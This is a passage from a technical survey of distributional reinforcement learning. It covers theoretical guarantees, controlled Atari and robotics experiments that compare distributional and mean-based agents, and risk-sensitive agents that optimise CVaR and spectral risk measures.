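Two other methods work on data from a single continuing run, without a simulator. *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2026) runs distributional TD without a projection and averages the estimates over time. It also runs many copies on the same transitions, and at each step every copy independently either skips the update or doubles its step size. The spread of the copies' averages around the original average approximates the spread of the original average around the true return distribution. The method gives confidence intervals for variance and CVaR, and a separate argument extends it to quantiles. It assumes finitely many states, bounded rewards, and a policy under which the process keeps returning to every state with no fixed period. Memory use is again a problem because there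 is no projection.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, keep a fixed number of quantiles and offer two kinds of confidence interval. The first is valid at a time T chosen in advance, and its length is proportional to 1/√T. It fails if someone checks it after every step and stops when the result seems favourable, because with enough checks one of the intervals will eventually miss its target. The second is valid at all times simultaneously, and its length is proportional to √(log log T / T), which they prove is the best possible rate. For T = 1,000,000, the extra factor √(log log T) is only about 1.6, though the constants also differ. Both kinds cover the quantile fixed point, which is not quite the same as the true quantiles.

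### Quantiles as a way to estimate means

Learning return distributions can sometimes help even when a program needs only the means. Rowland and colleagues argued this for quantile TD in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*.

Suppose a faulty sensor in the coin example once reports a reward of 1,000. Classical TD with α = 0.1 moves its estimate from 1 to about 101. The quantile TD update depends only on how many targets lie below each atom, so it moves the two atoms up by 0.025 and 0.075, and their mean from 1 to 1.05. An even larger reward would have the same effect. The noise in each quantile TD update therefore stays bounded even if the rewards have infinite variance, unlike the noise in classical TD.

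In return, the program's estimate of the mean has some bias. Take a single reward with P(R > x) = x^(−1.5) for x above 1, which has a mean of 3 and infinite variance. The mean of its 100 quantiles is about 2.69, because the highest atom replaces the top 1% of rewards with their median, which is far below their mean. With 1,000 quantiles it is 2.86. The plain average of n rewards has no bias, but its typical error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. Which method is better depends on the amount of data. If the tails are symmetric, the biases at the two ends cancel and quantiles have a clearer advantage.

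The argument requires that the mean exists, and it helps most when extreme rewards are common. Bounded steps can also slow learning. If the true mean is 1,000 and the atoms start near 0, a step size of 0.1 moves their mean by at most 0.05 per update, so reaching the true mean takes about 20,000 updates.

### Bounds that shrink with cost or variance

Kaiwen Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, give a different reason to learn distributions. Their agent tries to minimise a total cost between 0 and 1 in each of K episodes. Standard bounds on the agent's total cost in excess of the best policy's grow like √K. Their bound grows like √(C⋆K) plus a smaller term, where C⋆ is the best policy's mean cost per episode. If C⋆ is 0.01, the main term is a tenth as large.

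The mechanism is an inequality between two distributions p and q of a cost x. Writing p − q as (√p − √q)(√p + √q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|mean of p − mean of q| ≤ h √(2(mean of p + mean of q)), where h² = Σ(√p − √q)².

When distributions are fitted by maximum likelihood, the squared Hellinger distance h² between the fitted and true distributions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. If h² = 0.001, the two means can differ by 0.045 when both are near 0.5, but only by 0.006 when both are near 0.01. Fitting means by least squares doesn't guarantee this greater accuracy for small means, because it weights every situation equally, so noise from situations with high average costs can obscure precise information from those with low ones.

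Measuring x from the midpoint of the two means gives a similar inequality with variances:

|mean of p − mean of q| ≤ 2h √(variance of p + variance of q), if h² ≤ ½.

*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024), also co-written by Wang, builds on this idea to prove second-order bounds, which shrink with the variance of the return. In their main term, these are at least as good as the earlier bounds, because a cost between 0 and 1 never has a variance larger than its mean. They can be much better when costs are high but predictable.

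For a single decision, one can get a small-cost bound without learning the whole distribution by replacing each cost x with a coin flip that equals 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The flip has the same mean as the cost and only one parameter to fit, and the first inequality still applies. But the flip's variance depends only on its mean, so this method can't give the second-order bound.

Both papers allow very many states, but they make strong assumptions about the family of distributions from which the program chooses. Applying a Bellman update to any member of the family must produce another member. The process must also have enough structure for experience in some states to be informative about others. Learning from old data requires data that cover what a good policy would do.

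### Samples for static risk measures

Adding a stock to the state multiplies the number of states but not the amount of data needed. Each sampled transition can be used for every value of the stock, because the rest of the next state does not depend on the stock and the program can compute the new stock itself.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use this for undiscounted problems with T steps and costs between 0 and 1 per step. Like the CVaR formula, their objectives optimise an expected utility over a threshold. If the utility's slope never exceeds L, evaluating a policy to within ε takes about |S||A|T³L²/ε² samples in total, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Finding a near-optimal policy takes about |S||A|T⁴L²/ε². With L = 1, both bounds match the best possible rates for the mean. The evaluation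 bound assumes that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the stock; without this assumption, the bound grows by another factor of |S|.

For CVaR at level τ, L is 1/τ, so at τ = 0.05 the bounds are 400 times as large as for the mean. This factor is probably too large. At most a fraction τ of returns fall below the best threshold, so the average squared shortfall is at most τ times the squared range. The formula divides the shortfall by τ, which gives a variance of at most the squared range over τ. Estimating CVaR from independent complete runs of a fixed policy therefore takes about 1/τ times as much data as estimating a mean, or 20 times as much at τ = 0.05.

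### What remains open for neural networks

Most of these theorems assume a table with finitely many states and many samples from each one. A program that plays a video game from the screen may never see the same image twice, so it has to use a neural network to apply what it learns in one state to others. An update for one state then changes the return distributions of many.

The convergence proofs do not apply when a neural network is fitted to the return distributions. They rely on a projection that acts on each state separately and never increases the distance between distributions. Fitting a network is also a kind of projection, but it can reduce the error in common states by increasing it in rare ones, so the largest error over all states may grow. Cheng and colleagues report finite-sample guarantees for categorical TD with linear function approximation, which combines fixed features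 with adjustable weights. A deep network, however, also learns the features. Its data come from a policy that keeps changing, so the samples are neither independent nor spread evenly over the states.

Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to which method will work better on a given task. Two algorithms with the same bound can perform very differently, because few real problems resemble the processes that make the bounds tight. The exact agreement between categorical and classical means is another result that holds for tables but not, in general, for deep networks. In a deep network, fitting the rest of the distribution changes the shared weights, which changes the estimated means.

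## Controlled experiments on average reward

Many programs learn return distributions but use only their means to choose actions. Such programs have beaten ordinary ones on video games since 2017, even though the rest of the distribution seems unnecessary when the goal is average reward. Later experiments tried to find out how much of the gain comes from learning the distribution and how much from other changes made at the same time.

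### From projected updates to training losses

The ordinary program in most of these comparisons is DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind published in 2015. Its neural network takes the screen image as input and outputs an estimate of the mean return Q(s,a) for each action. The program stores past transitions, draws random batches of them and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the target r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′). A copy of the network, updated less often, computes the Q values in the target.

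C51, the program introduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, keeps this design but outputs 51 probabilities per action, on fixed locations from −10 to 10. A softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides by their total, makes the probabilities positive with sum 1. For each transition, the program picks the next action with the highest mean, scales and shifts its distribution, and applies the categorical projection. It then reduces the cross-entropy

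−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where p is the projected target and q the network's prediction. Image classifiers use the same loss.

Minimizing Wasserstein distance can teach a program the wrong distribution when it sees one outcome at a time, even though the contraction proofs use that distance. Suppose a reward is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, and the program assigns probability q to a reward of 1. The distance from the prediction to a single observed outcome is 1 − q after a 1 and q after a 0. The average distance, 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, is lowest at q = 1, so the program would learn that the reward is always 1. Cross-entropy avoids this error because its average is lowest at the true probability, q = 0.7.

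QR-DQN, which Dabney and colleagues built on the quantile representation, avoids this problem with a loss from economics. Its network outputs 200 locations per action. For a location θ at level τ and a target outcome x, the loss is τ(x − θ) if x is above θ and (1 − τ)(θ − x) if x is below. Gradient descent on this loss gives the quantile TD update. QR-DQN also smooths the kink at x = θ, because the researchers suspected that the abrupt change of slope would hamper a neural network.

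The third program, IQN, comes from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its network takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. Each training step uses randomly drawn levels, so the network learns the whole quantile function instead of a fixed list of quantiles. The program estimates a mean by averaging the outputs for a sample of levels.

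### Scores on Atari games

All three programs played 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, a standard benchmark at the time. Researchers rescale the results so that random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% |
| Best earlier variant of DQN in the comparison | 592% | 172% |
| C51 | 701% | 178% |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% |
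| IQN | 1,019% | 218% |

C51 beat DQN in 50 games, and QR-DQN beat DQN in 54. The gains are too widespread to be an accident of a few games, but the exact figures are less reliable. C51's mean was first published as 1,010%, but some test runs in one game, Atlantis, had lasted longer than the usual 30 minutes. Applying the limit cut the Atlantis score from 22,824% to 5,199%, which lowered the mean over 57 games by 309 points and left the median unchanged. The table also uses each program's best test result during training, which favours programs whose results fluctuate.

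A comparison of this kind measures the effect of a whole training recipe. QR-DQN differs from DQN in its output layer and loss, but it also uses a different optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) and makes fewer random moves during training. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that giving DQN the newer optimiser narrows the gap to distributional programs. The scores show that the new recipe works better than the old one, but they don't show that an accurate return distribution is the reason.

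The C51 experiments give some hints about the reason for its gain. On the five games used for tuning, more locations always gave better results. C51 treats all returns above 10 as equal, but this limit alone does not explain the gain, because a similar limit on DQN's values made DQN worse in most games. In Space Invaders, C51 assigned considerable probability to a return of 0 for three actions that would lose the game. The researchers suggest that C51 succeeds because it represents losing and surviving as separate outcomes instead of averaging them. However, the agent still averages them when it chooses an action, so something else must link the separate outcomes to better choices.

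### Taking one component away

*Rainbow* (2017) tested the distributional component more directly. Its program combined six improvements to DQN, including C51's output and loss, and the researchers then removed one at a time. The complete program had a median score of 223%, against 164% for DQN with the distributional component alone. (The C51 paper reports 178% for essentially the same program, which gives some idea of how scores vary between studies.)

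Removing the distributional component did the third most damage, after removing the component that replays surprising transitions more often and the one that uses rewards from several steps in each target. The program without distributions did as well as the complete one for the first 40 million frames. It later fell behind, mainly in games where play was already near or above human level.

*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) is consistent with this timing. With only 10 million frames of training, removing the distributional component made no significant difference, and neither did replacing C51 with QR-DQN, so the final program omitted distributional learning. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) still ranks distributional learning third by effect on performance, although this ranking comes from the original experiment.

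Other changes can improve average reward as much as learning distributions does. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes a variant of DQN that adds a multiple of the logarithm of the policy's action probability to each reward. This variant beat C51 while learning only mean returns. Adding the same change to IQN produced the best Atari program of the time, so the change and distributional learning were at least partly complementary.

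### Why the distribution should make no difference

The gains are puzzling because categorical and ordinary TD learning compute the same means when their estimates are stored in a table, and so lead to the same actions and reward.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used this observation as the basis for a method that feeds an ordinary and a distributional learner the same transitions and checks whether their means ever differ. If the means never differ, the distributional learner can't have less noisy estimates or identify the best action more reliably, two advantages that people had proposed.

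The means also agree in some linear models, which predict by multiplying fixed features of the state by adjustable weights. With locations z₁, …, z_K spaced 1 apart and cumulative probabilities F₁, …, F_K, the mean is

z_K − (F₁ + … + F_{K−1}),

provided F_K = 1. Suppose the model predicts each Fᵢ linearly and learns by reducing the squared Cramér distance. Each update then adds α(Fᵢ′ − Fᵢ) times the features to the weights for Fᵢ, where F′ is the target. Adding up these corrections, with the minus sign from the formula, changes the weights for the mean by α(target mean − predicted mean) times the features, exactly as in ordinary TD learning.

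The means can differ, even when the distributions are stored in a table, if the program takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the individual probabilities instead of the cumulative ones. On a 12-by-12 grid world, the cumulative version exactly matched ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random numbers. The version using individual probabilities did better in some runs and worse in others, with no clear advantage overall.

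The softmax in C51 also breaks the agreement. With locations 0, 1 and 2, a target of (0, ½, ½) has a mean of 1.5. If the prediction is (¼, ½, ¼), a small step of size α on the softmax inputs raises the predicted mean by about 0.125α. If the prediction is (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), which also has a mean of 1, the same step raises the mean by only about 0.025α. With a squared loss on the means, the correction would be the same in both cases.

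Lyle and colleagues found that learning a distribution did not always improve performance on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. With fixed features, a linear version of DQN learned faster than the distributional versions and performed better when there were few features. When a small neural network learned the features, C51 generally beat DQN, although both eventually reached the same score on the pole-balancing task. A third program, which also learned a distribution but used the squared Cramér distance and no softmax, did worse than C51, especially on the pendulum. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the earlier layers of the network and the softmax. Their analysis does not cover quantile programs, whose projection can change the mean even when the estimates are stored in a table.

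### A classification loss without the return distribution

C51 differs from DQN both in its loss and in what it predicts. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by training networks with C51's loss on targets that contain only a mean.

| Method | Target for each transition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | the number r + γ max Q | squared error |
| Two-Hot | the same number, split between the two nearest locations | cross-entropy |
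| HL-Gauss | the same number, blurred over about six locations | cross-entropy |
| C51 | the projected return distribution | cross-entropy |

For example, suppose the reward is 0, there is no discounting, and the return from the next state is 0 or 2 with equal probability. C51's target keeps this randomness by putting half of the probability at 0 and half at 2. Two-Hot and HL-Gauss use only the mean return, which is 1. Two-Hot puts all of the probability at 1, while HL-Gauss centers a bell curve at 1 and gives each location the area under the part of the curve nearest to it.

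Two-Hot and HL-Gauss keep some randomness, because different transitions from the same state give different targets and the network learns to predict their mixture. Farebrother and colleagues point out that Two-Hot is the same algorithm as the one-step distributional method, which keeps only the randomness of the next reward and state. HL-Gauss also blurs the targets by a fixed amount.

Each of the four methods trained on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game and the newer optimiser. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, the squared loss and Two-Hot. The ranking uses the average of the middle half of scores, so a single game like Atlantis cannot decide it. HL-Gauss beat the squared loss in about three-quarters of the games, and in half of them by at least 10%. It also beat C51 when the programs learned from a fixed set of recorded games. In that setting, scores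 with the squared loss fell during long training, while those with HL-Gauss and C51 stayed stable.

A method that discards most of the return distribution therefore outperformed one that keeps it, which is strong evidence that the distribution was not necessary for C51's gains on Atari. Cross-entropy alone was not sufficient for those gains, since Two-Hot uses it and did worse than the squared loss in the main comparison.

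The advantage of HL-Gauss persisted in larger networks. One network with 80 million weights learned 40 Atari games from recordings and scored about 45% above the best earlier result, which came from C51. Each configuration was run only once because the experiment took so many resources. Replacing the squared loss with HL-Gauss also raised the best performance by 67% in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to pick up 17 kinds of object. In chess, networks trained with HL-Gauss to imitate the position scores of the program Stockfish solved more puzzles than networks trained on targets that put all probability in one bin. But the chess task is supervised learning and involves no Bellman updates.

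Their experiment with a language model used Wordle, a game in which a player has six attempts to guess a word. They trained a transformer with 125 million weights on recordings of mediocre play to predict the value of each next piece of text, then tested whether it could find the word in one turn from a partly played game. HL-Gauss had a higher success rate than the squared loss at several strengths of the penalty that keeps the model close to the recorded play, and at one of them it was about 40% better. This supports using a classification loss for values in language models. It doesn't test return distributions, because HL-Gauss backs up only means. A short word game is also very different from the long tasks that current models perform, and the result doesn't apply to some popular ways of training language models, which learn no value function.

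### Testing the explanations

The C51 paper suggested that predicting many probabilities gives the network more to learn from, and so improves its features. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by taking networks trained on Atari, replacing the last layer with a new linear layer, and training only that layer to play again. Features learned with cross-entropy led to better play than features learned with the squared loss, and features learned with HL-Gauss led to the best play. Cross-entropy does seem to improve the features, but the network does not need to predict full return distributions to get this benefit.

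The second explanation is that the loss is well behaved. The softmax keeps every predicted value within the chosen range, which might by itself prevent training from going wrong, but combining the softmax with a squared loss brought no gain. Blurring the target with a bell curve did help, and many widths beat Two-Hot. The best width, measured in units of return, stayed about the same for 21, 51, 101 and 201 locations. If blurring only discouraged overconfidence, the best width would probably depend on the number of locations. The network seems to use the fact that neighbouring locations stand for similar returns.

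Another part of the reason is probably that, in control, the targets change whenever the policy does. When Farebrother and colleagues evaluated the fixed policy that had produced the recorded data, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over the squared loss disappeared. In a separate test on images, they repeatedly increased the numbers that a network had to predict. Networks trained with a squared loss gradually became slower to fit new targets, while those trained with a classification loss did not.

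Cross-entropy may also cope better with noise. When the researchers added random amounts to the recorded rewards, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than the squared loss. Their test of random transitions is inconclusive because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the result. Atari experiments usually repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, and the researchers removed this randomness. According to the text, HL-Gauss then lost its advantage over the squared loss, but according to the figure caption, it has an advantage only without the randomness.

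The statistical argument for quantiles is different. Extreme rewards move a quantile estimate by only a bounded amount. *Estimating Uncertainty with Implicit Quantile Network* (2024) mentions a similar explanation for IQN's success, that it avoids the noisy corrections that random targets cause in DQN. This is plausible where rewards have heavy tails, but it probably explains little of the gain on Atari, where the standard set-up clips every reward to between −1 and 1 and DQN already limits the size of each correction. Farebrother and colleagues regard the statistical benefits as compatible with their own results. HL-Gauss keeps C51's loss but removes the return distribution, and no experiment described here does the same for quantiles.

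### Results from 2025 and 2026

A richer model of the distribution could still help on harder tasks. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, replace fixed locations and quantiles with flow matching, a technique from image generation. The program draws a random number from a normal distribution and moves it along a learned velocity field v from time 0 to time 1, where it becomes a sample of the return. Training pushes the field towards

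v(z | t, s, a) = v((z − r)/γ | t, s′, a′),

which carries the shift and scaling of the Bellman update over to velocities. A velocity of zero everywhere also satisfies this equation, and early versions did fail on some tasks. The researchers therefore added a second loss, with targets built from sampled returns as in ordinary TD learning. The program also gives transitions up to twice as much weight when it estimates that their returns are more spread out.

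Value Flows tests its method on simulated robot tasks, with all learning done from fixed recordings. The table gives success rates in per cent, each averaged over five tasks and eight runs. FQL did best on average among the programs that learn only mean returns. IQN and CODAC use quantiles to represent the return distribution.

| Tasks | FQL | C51 | IQN | CODAC | Value Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
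| Moving two cubes | 29 | 2 | 42 | 61 | 69 |
| Moving three cubes | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 30 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 87 |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 17 | 0 | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| Drawer, window and locks | 56 | 4 | 40 | 55 | 59 |
| Average | 27 | 1 | 26 | 32 | 51 |

Value Flows is clearly the best program here, mostly because of the 3 × 3 puzzle. Learning a distribution does not guarantee success, since IQN did no better than FQL on average and C51 almost always failed. On another 12 tasks with a robot hand, Value Flows succeeded 50% of the time, while an older program that learns only mean returns succeeded 59% of the time.

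Dong and colleagues also measured accuracy on one of the drawer-and-window tasks. The Wasserstein error of Value Flows was a third of that of the next best distributional program. CODAC's distribution collapsed to a single peak, yet its success rate on this group of tasks was only four points lower than Value Flows'. So a more accurate distribution may not bring much more reward. Value Flows and FQL also choose actions differently, which complicates the comparison between them. Value Flows draws several candidates from a policy that imitates the recordings and takes the one with the highest estimated mean, while FQL trains a separate policy to maximise the estimated values.

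In Value Flows, choosing the strength of the second loss well improved results on the 3 × 3 puzzle by a factor of 2.6. Giving extra weight to uncertain transitions raised success by 60% on average over two sets of tasks. This weighting uses the distribution most directly, because it depends on the estimated spread. One could test its contribution further by giving the same weights to a program that learns only means.

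Mousseau and colleagues provide a more closely matched comparison with φTD, their method based on characteristic functions. They used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and gave four distributional programs the same network and 10 million steps of training. The scores are averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | φTD | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 74 ± 1 | 73 ± 1 | 73 ± 5 | 74 ± 2 |
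| Breakout | 105 ± 13 | 92 ± 5 | 108 ± 9 | 103 ± 14 |
| Freeway | 64 ± 1 | 45 ± 33 | 65 ± 1 | 65 ± 0.5 |
| Space Invaders | 148 ± 11 | 143 ± 14 | 156 ± 11 | 153 ± 9 |

φTD had much smaller errors than the categorical method when both fitted known reward distributions, but it has no consistent advantage in these games. C51's wide interval on Freeway suggests that some of its runs failed. Against PQN, a recent relative of DQN that learns only means, several versions of φTD did about equally well on MinAtar and on Craftax, a larger survival game, and some did better in individual games.

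More detailed distributions did not help much either. With mixtures of 10, 20, 51 and 100 normal distributions, φTD scored 25.7, 24.3, 26.1 and 24.3 in Breakout. This test used a different set-up, so these scores are not comparable with the 105 in the table.

The choice of frequencies had a far larger effect. φTD estimates its loss at randomly drawn frequencies, and in theory, it should draw low ones more often. With the quantile format, it scored 22 in Breakout and 80 in Space Invaders when it did so, but 0 and 6 when it drew all frequencies in a fixed range equally often.

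## Controlled experiments on risk-sensitive goals

A program that maximises average reward can discard most of the return distribution and still play well, as HL-Gauss did on Atari. With a risk-sensitive goal, the rest of the distribution also affects the program's choice of action, so errors there change its behaviour. Most such goals also require the stock, a running record of past reward. Several experiments have tested whether neural networks can learn to use a stock, and whether agents with one outperform simpler agents that reapply a risk measure at every step.

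### A network with the stock as an input

Ávila Pires and colleagues turned their theory into a program, DηN (pronounced "din"), by making two changes to QR-DQN. First, the network receives the stock c as well as the screen image. It passes c through a linear layer and adds the result to its encoding of the image. Second, although the network still outputs quantiles of the future return G, DηN chooses the action with the highest mean of f(c + G) instead of the highest mean return. It does this both when it acts and when it computes its training targets.

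The first tests used four-by-four grids, with 30 training runs and 200 evaluation episodes per setting. The starting stock varied at random during training so that one network learned to act at many stocks.

With f(x) = −|x|, a starting stock of −5 gives the agent a target return of 5. In one grid, one corner gives a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1. At γ = 0.997, targets of 7, 3 and −8 produced average returns of 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. Much of the error arose because no combination of discounted rewards matches these targets exactly. When the targets were returns the agent had already produced, it came within about 0.03 every time. In another grid, with γ = ½ and a single rewarding cell worth 2, the agent learned to wait until discounting had reduced the reward to the target. For a target of 0.25, for example, it collects the reward on the fourth step.

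The CVaR test has a safe exit with a reward of 1 and a risky exit with a reward of 3. To reach the risky exit, the agent must cross a cell that gives a reward of −2 half of the time, so its return is roughly 3 or 1. The −2 comes one step before the 3, so discounting leaves the bad outcome at 0.988, slightly less than the 0.994 from the safe exit. The safe exit therefore has the better CVaR at levels τ up to about ½, and the risky exit has the better CVaR above that. In line with this, DηN went to the safe exit at low τ and chose the risky one more often as τ rose. The same trained network was used at every τ, with only the starting stock changed.

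Some episodes ended with a return of 0, which is a bad result at any τ. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to the choice of starting stock. The program searches a grid of starting stocks with the CVaR formula, using imperfectly learned return distributions, so it can pick a stock at which no action seems to risk a shortfall. All actions then score 0, and the agent moves at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ makes a negative stock more negative at every step, until no possible return can make up for it.

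DηN can also seek risk by maximising the mean of the best fraction τ of returns. In a test of this goal, the agent could move only down or right. Going straight down passes three cells that each give a reward of 1.5 or 0 with equal probability, while going right first leads to a guaranteed 2.99. For τ up to 0.1, the agent got the maximum of about 4.5 in roughly one episode in eight, the highest rate possible. At τ = 0.01 it got nothing in only about 3% of episodes, although all three cells give 0 with probability 1/8. Once the maximum was out of reach, all actions scored the same, so the agent moved at random and often reached a cell with a guaranteed reward. With τ near 1 the goal is almost the ordinary mean, yet the average return was about 2.6 instead of 2.99. The researchers again suspect errors in the starting stock.

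A steep utility function magnifies such errors. In another grid, the agent had to finish quickly without letting its reward fall below a limit, and each unit of shortfall counted as much as 50 steps. With a limit of −7, the agent could stay above the limit on the shortest route, which took three steps and reduced its reward by just under 6. The agent took 3.4 steps on average. When each unit of shortfall counted as much as 500 steps, it averaged 6.0 steps, although the shortest route was still the best. A small error in the estimated shortfall, multiplied by 500, can outweigh the steps that the short route saves.

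### The same goal in a table

Muni and colleagues avoided the errors of neural networks by storing a value for each state, action and stock in a table, with 5,000 stocks. Their robot crosses a map to a goal. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for driving into a crater, and it sometimes moves in the wrong direction. They used value iteration on the known model and Q-learning on sampled transitions. They ran each method with 10 random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 10,000 journeys.

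As τ fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot increasingly took a longer route and drove into fewer craters. At low τ, both methods achieved a higher CVaR than a policy that maximises the mean. The two methods agreed closely except for τ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes and Q-learning's results varied more. Refining the grid of stocks also narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the best CVaR, as the theory predicts.

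These results confirm that the method works on a small problem. They don't show that it beats a greedy risk measure, because the only baseline maximises the mean.

### Requested scores in Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues tried DηN on a harder problem, the Atari game Pong, where a point won counts as 1 and a point lost as −1. They again used a single network to aim for different returns, and repeated the training 12 times. They shortened the game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because discounting makes late points nearly worthless. At 15 actions per second and γ = 0.997, a point counts for 0.32 after 25 seconds and 0.07 after a minute.

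| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Random starting stocks alone did not provide enough variety in these longer episodes, so the researchers took recorded sequences of play and recalculated the stocks from a new starting value between −9 and 9. They could not reproduce the results without this step. The recalculated sequences are valid training data because the ball moves the same way whatever the stock is. Muni and colleagues rely on the same fact when they update all 5,000 stocks after each transition.

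However, changing the stocks does not generate new gameplay. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that the request for a return of 4 failed because the data contained too few high scores. That return may also have been impossible, since it requires winning about seven points without losing any if the points are spread evenly over 25 seconds.

### Agents that apply a risk measure at every step

Many earlier risk-sensitive agents have no stock. At each step, they apply a risk measure to the distribution of the return still to come and take the action with the best result. IQN makes this easy because averaging its quantiles over levels from 0 to τ, instead of 0 to 1, gives CVaR. In 2020, Ma and colleagues applied the idea to soft actor-critic, in which a critic network estimates returns, an actor network chooses actions, and the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably.

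Under the greedy rule, the agent always picks the action with the best CVaR from that moment on, assuming that it will keep using the same rule. The goal therefore differs from state to state, and the choices together need not form a plan that is good when judged from the start. The rule doesn't maximise static CVaR, because it doesn't account for past reward, or nested CVaR, because it passes back whole distributions instead of risk-adjusted numbers.

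Lim and Malik proposed a partial remedy in 2022, aimed at static CVaR. Their agent starts with a threshold for the total return and adjusts it after every reward, which is equivalent to tracking a stock. It uses the threshold to choose actions, but its return distributions depend only on the state and action. If the best way to continue depends on the threshold, a single distribution must represent several different futures.

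They showed that the optimal policy corresponds to a fixed point of their update. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), which proposes a rival method, objects that they did not prove convergence to this fixed point. It adds that the threshold comes from learned return distributions, so errors in those distributions can lead to the wrong policy. Their method also assumes that some policy based only on the current state is optimal, which is not true of the two-step gamble.

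### Greedy and stock-based agents compared

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, compared a greedy agent with two agents that receive past reward as an input. All three are variants of QR-DQN. One of the agents that receive past reward follows the CVaR method in the textbook by Bellemare and colleagues. The other, QR-SRM, can optimise any spectral risk measure (a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels), such as half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.2.

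QR-SRM alternates between using its current estimate of the return distribution at the start to choose a utility function that matches the risk measure, and learning the best policy for that utility. With exact calculations, no round makes the policy worse, but the process can stop before it finds the best one. In the two-step gamble with τ = ½, suppose the first policy always takes the 4, so the total is 4 or 10. If the program uses the lowest valid median, 4, as its threshold, the total never falls below the threshold, so no other policy can score better. CVaR then stays at 4, although 5 is possible.

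The main test was a simulated market in which an asset's price tends to return to a long-run average. The results in the table are averages over several training runs.

| Agent | Goal | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | mean | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| Greedy | CVaR at 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
| Textbook method | CVaR at 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.28 | −0.41 |
| QR-SRM | CVaR at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
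| Greedy | CVaR at 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Textbook method | CVaR at 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.27 |
| QR-SRM | CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |

When the goal was CVaR at 0.5, the stock-based agents did about twice as well as the greedy one. At 0.2, the greedy agent had the best CVaR, though its lead over QR-SRM was about the size of the variation between runs. No greedy policy can beat the optimum for static CVaR, so the stock-based agents must have fallen short of it, although they earned a higher mean than the greedy agent.

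The second comparison, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, was much noisier. Among the agents trained for CVaR at 0.2, QR-SRM scored −13.5 on that measure, the greedy agent −18.8 and the textbook method −19.1. The greedy agent's standard deviation across runs was 32, so this ranking means little. Surprisingly, QR-SRM scored better on the same measure when it was trained for the mean alone (−8.1) or for an equal mix of mean and CVaR (−2.9). One likely reason is that CVaR ignores good outcomes, so an agent trained for it alone may not learn enough from its successful landings.

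### Robots and simulated patients

Comparing different programs can confuse the effect of the risk measure with the effects of their other differences. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, give results for three actor-critic programs, each with and without a risk-sensitive goal. Two of them, AC and TD3, use a static risk measure and receive past reward as an input. The third, the distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), applies its risk measure greedily.

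The experiments tested the programs on three simulated robots with random penalties. The two-legged Walker2D, for example, loses 30 points with probability 0.1 at each step while it leans too far. The risk-sensitive goal weights the mean by 0.2 and CVaR at level 0.2 by 0.8. The table shows CVaR at level 0.2, averaged over five runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

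| Program and goal | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, mean | 76 | 95 | 67 |
| TD3, static | 93 | 99 | 94 |
| AC, mean | 40 | 105 | 85 |
| AC, static | 89 | 97 | 85 |
| DSAC, mean | 68 | 53 | 31 |
| DSAC, greedy | 70 | 47 | 27 |

The static goal produced large gains in three of the six comparisons and little change or a small loss in the others. Moghimi and Ku also count AC on Walker2D as an improvement, but its CVaR barely changed and its mean fell from 97 to 90. The greedy goal never helped much. Some of the static version's gains over ordinary TD3 may come from learning a return distribution, since ordinary TD3 learns only mean returns.

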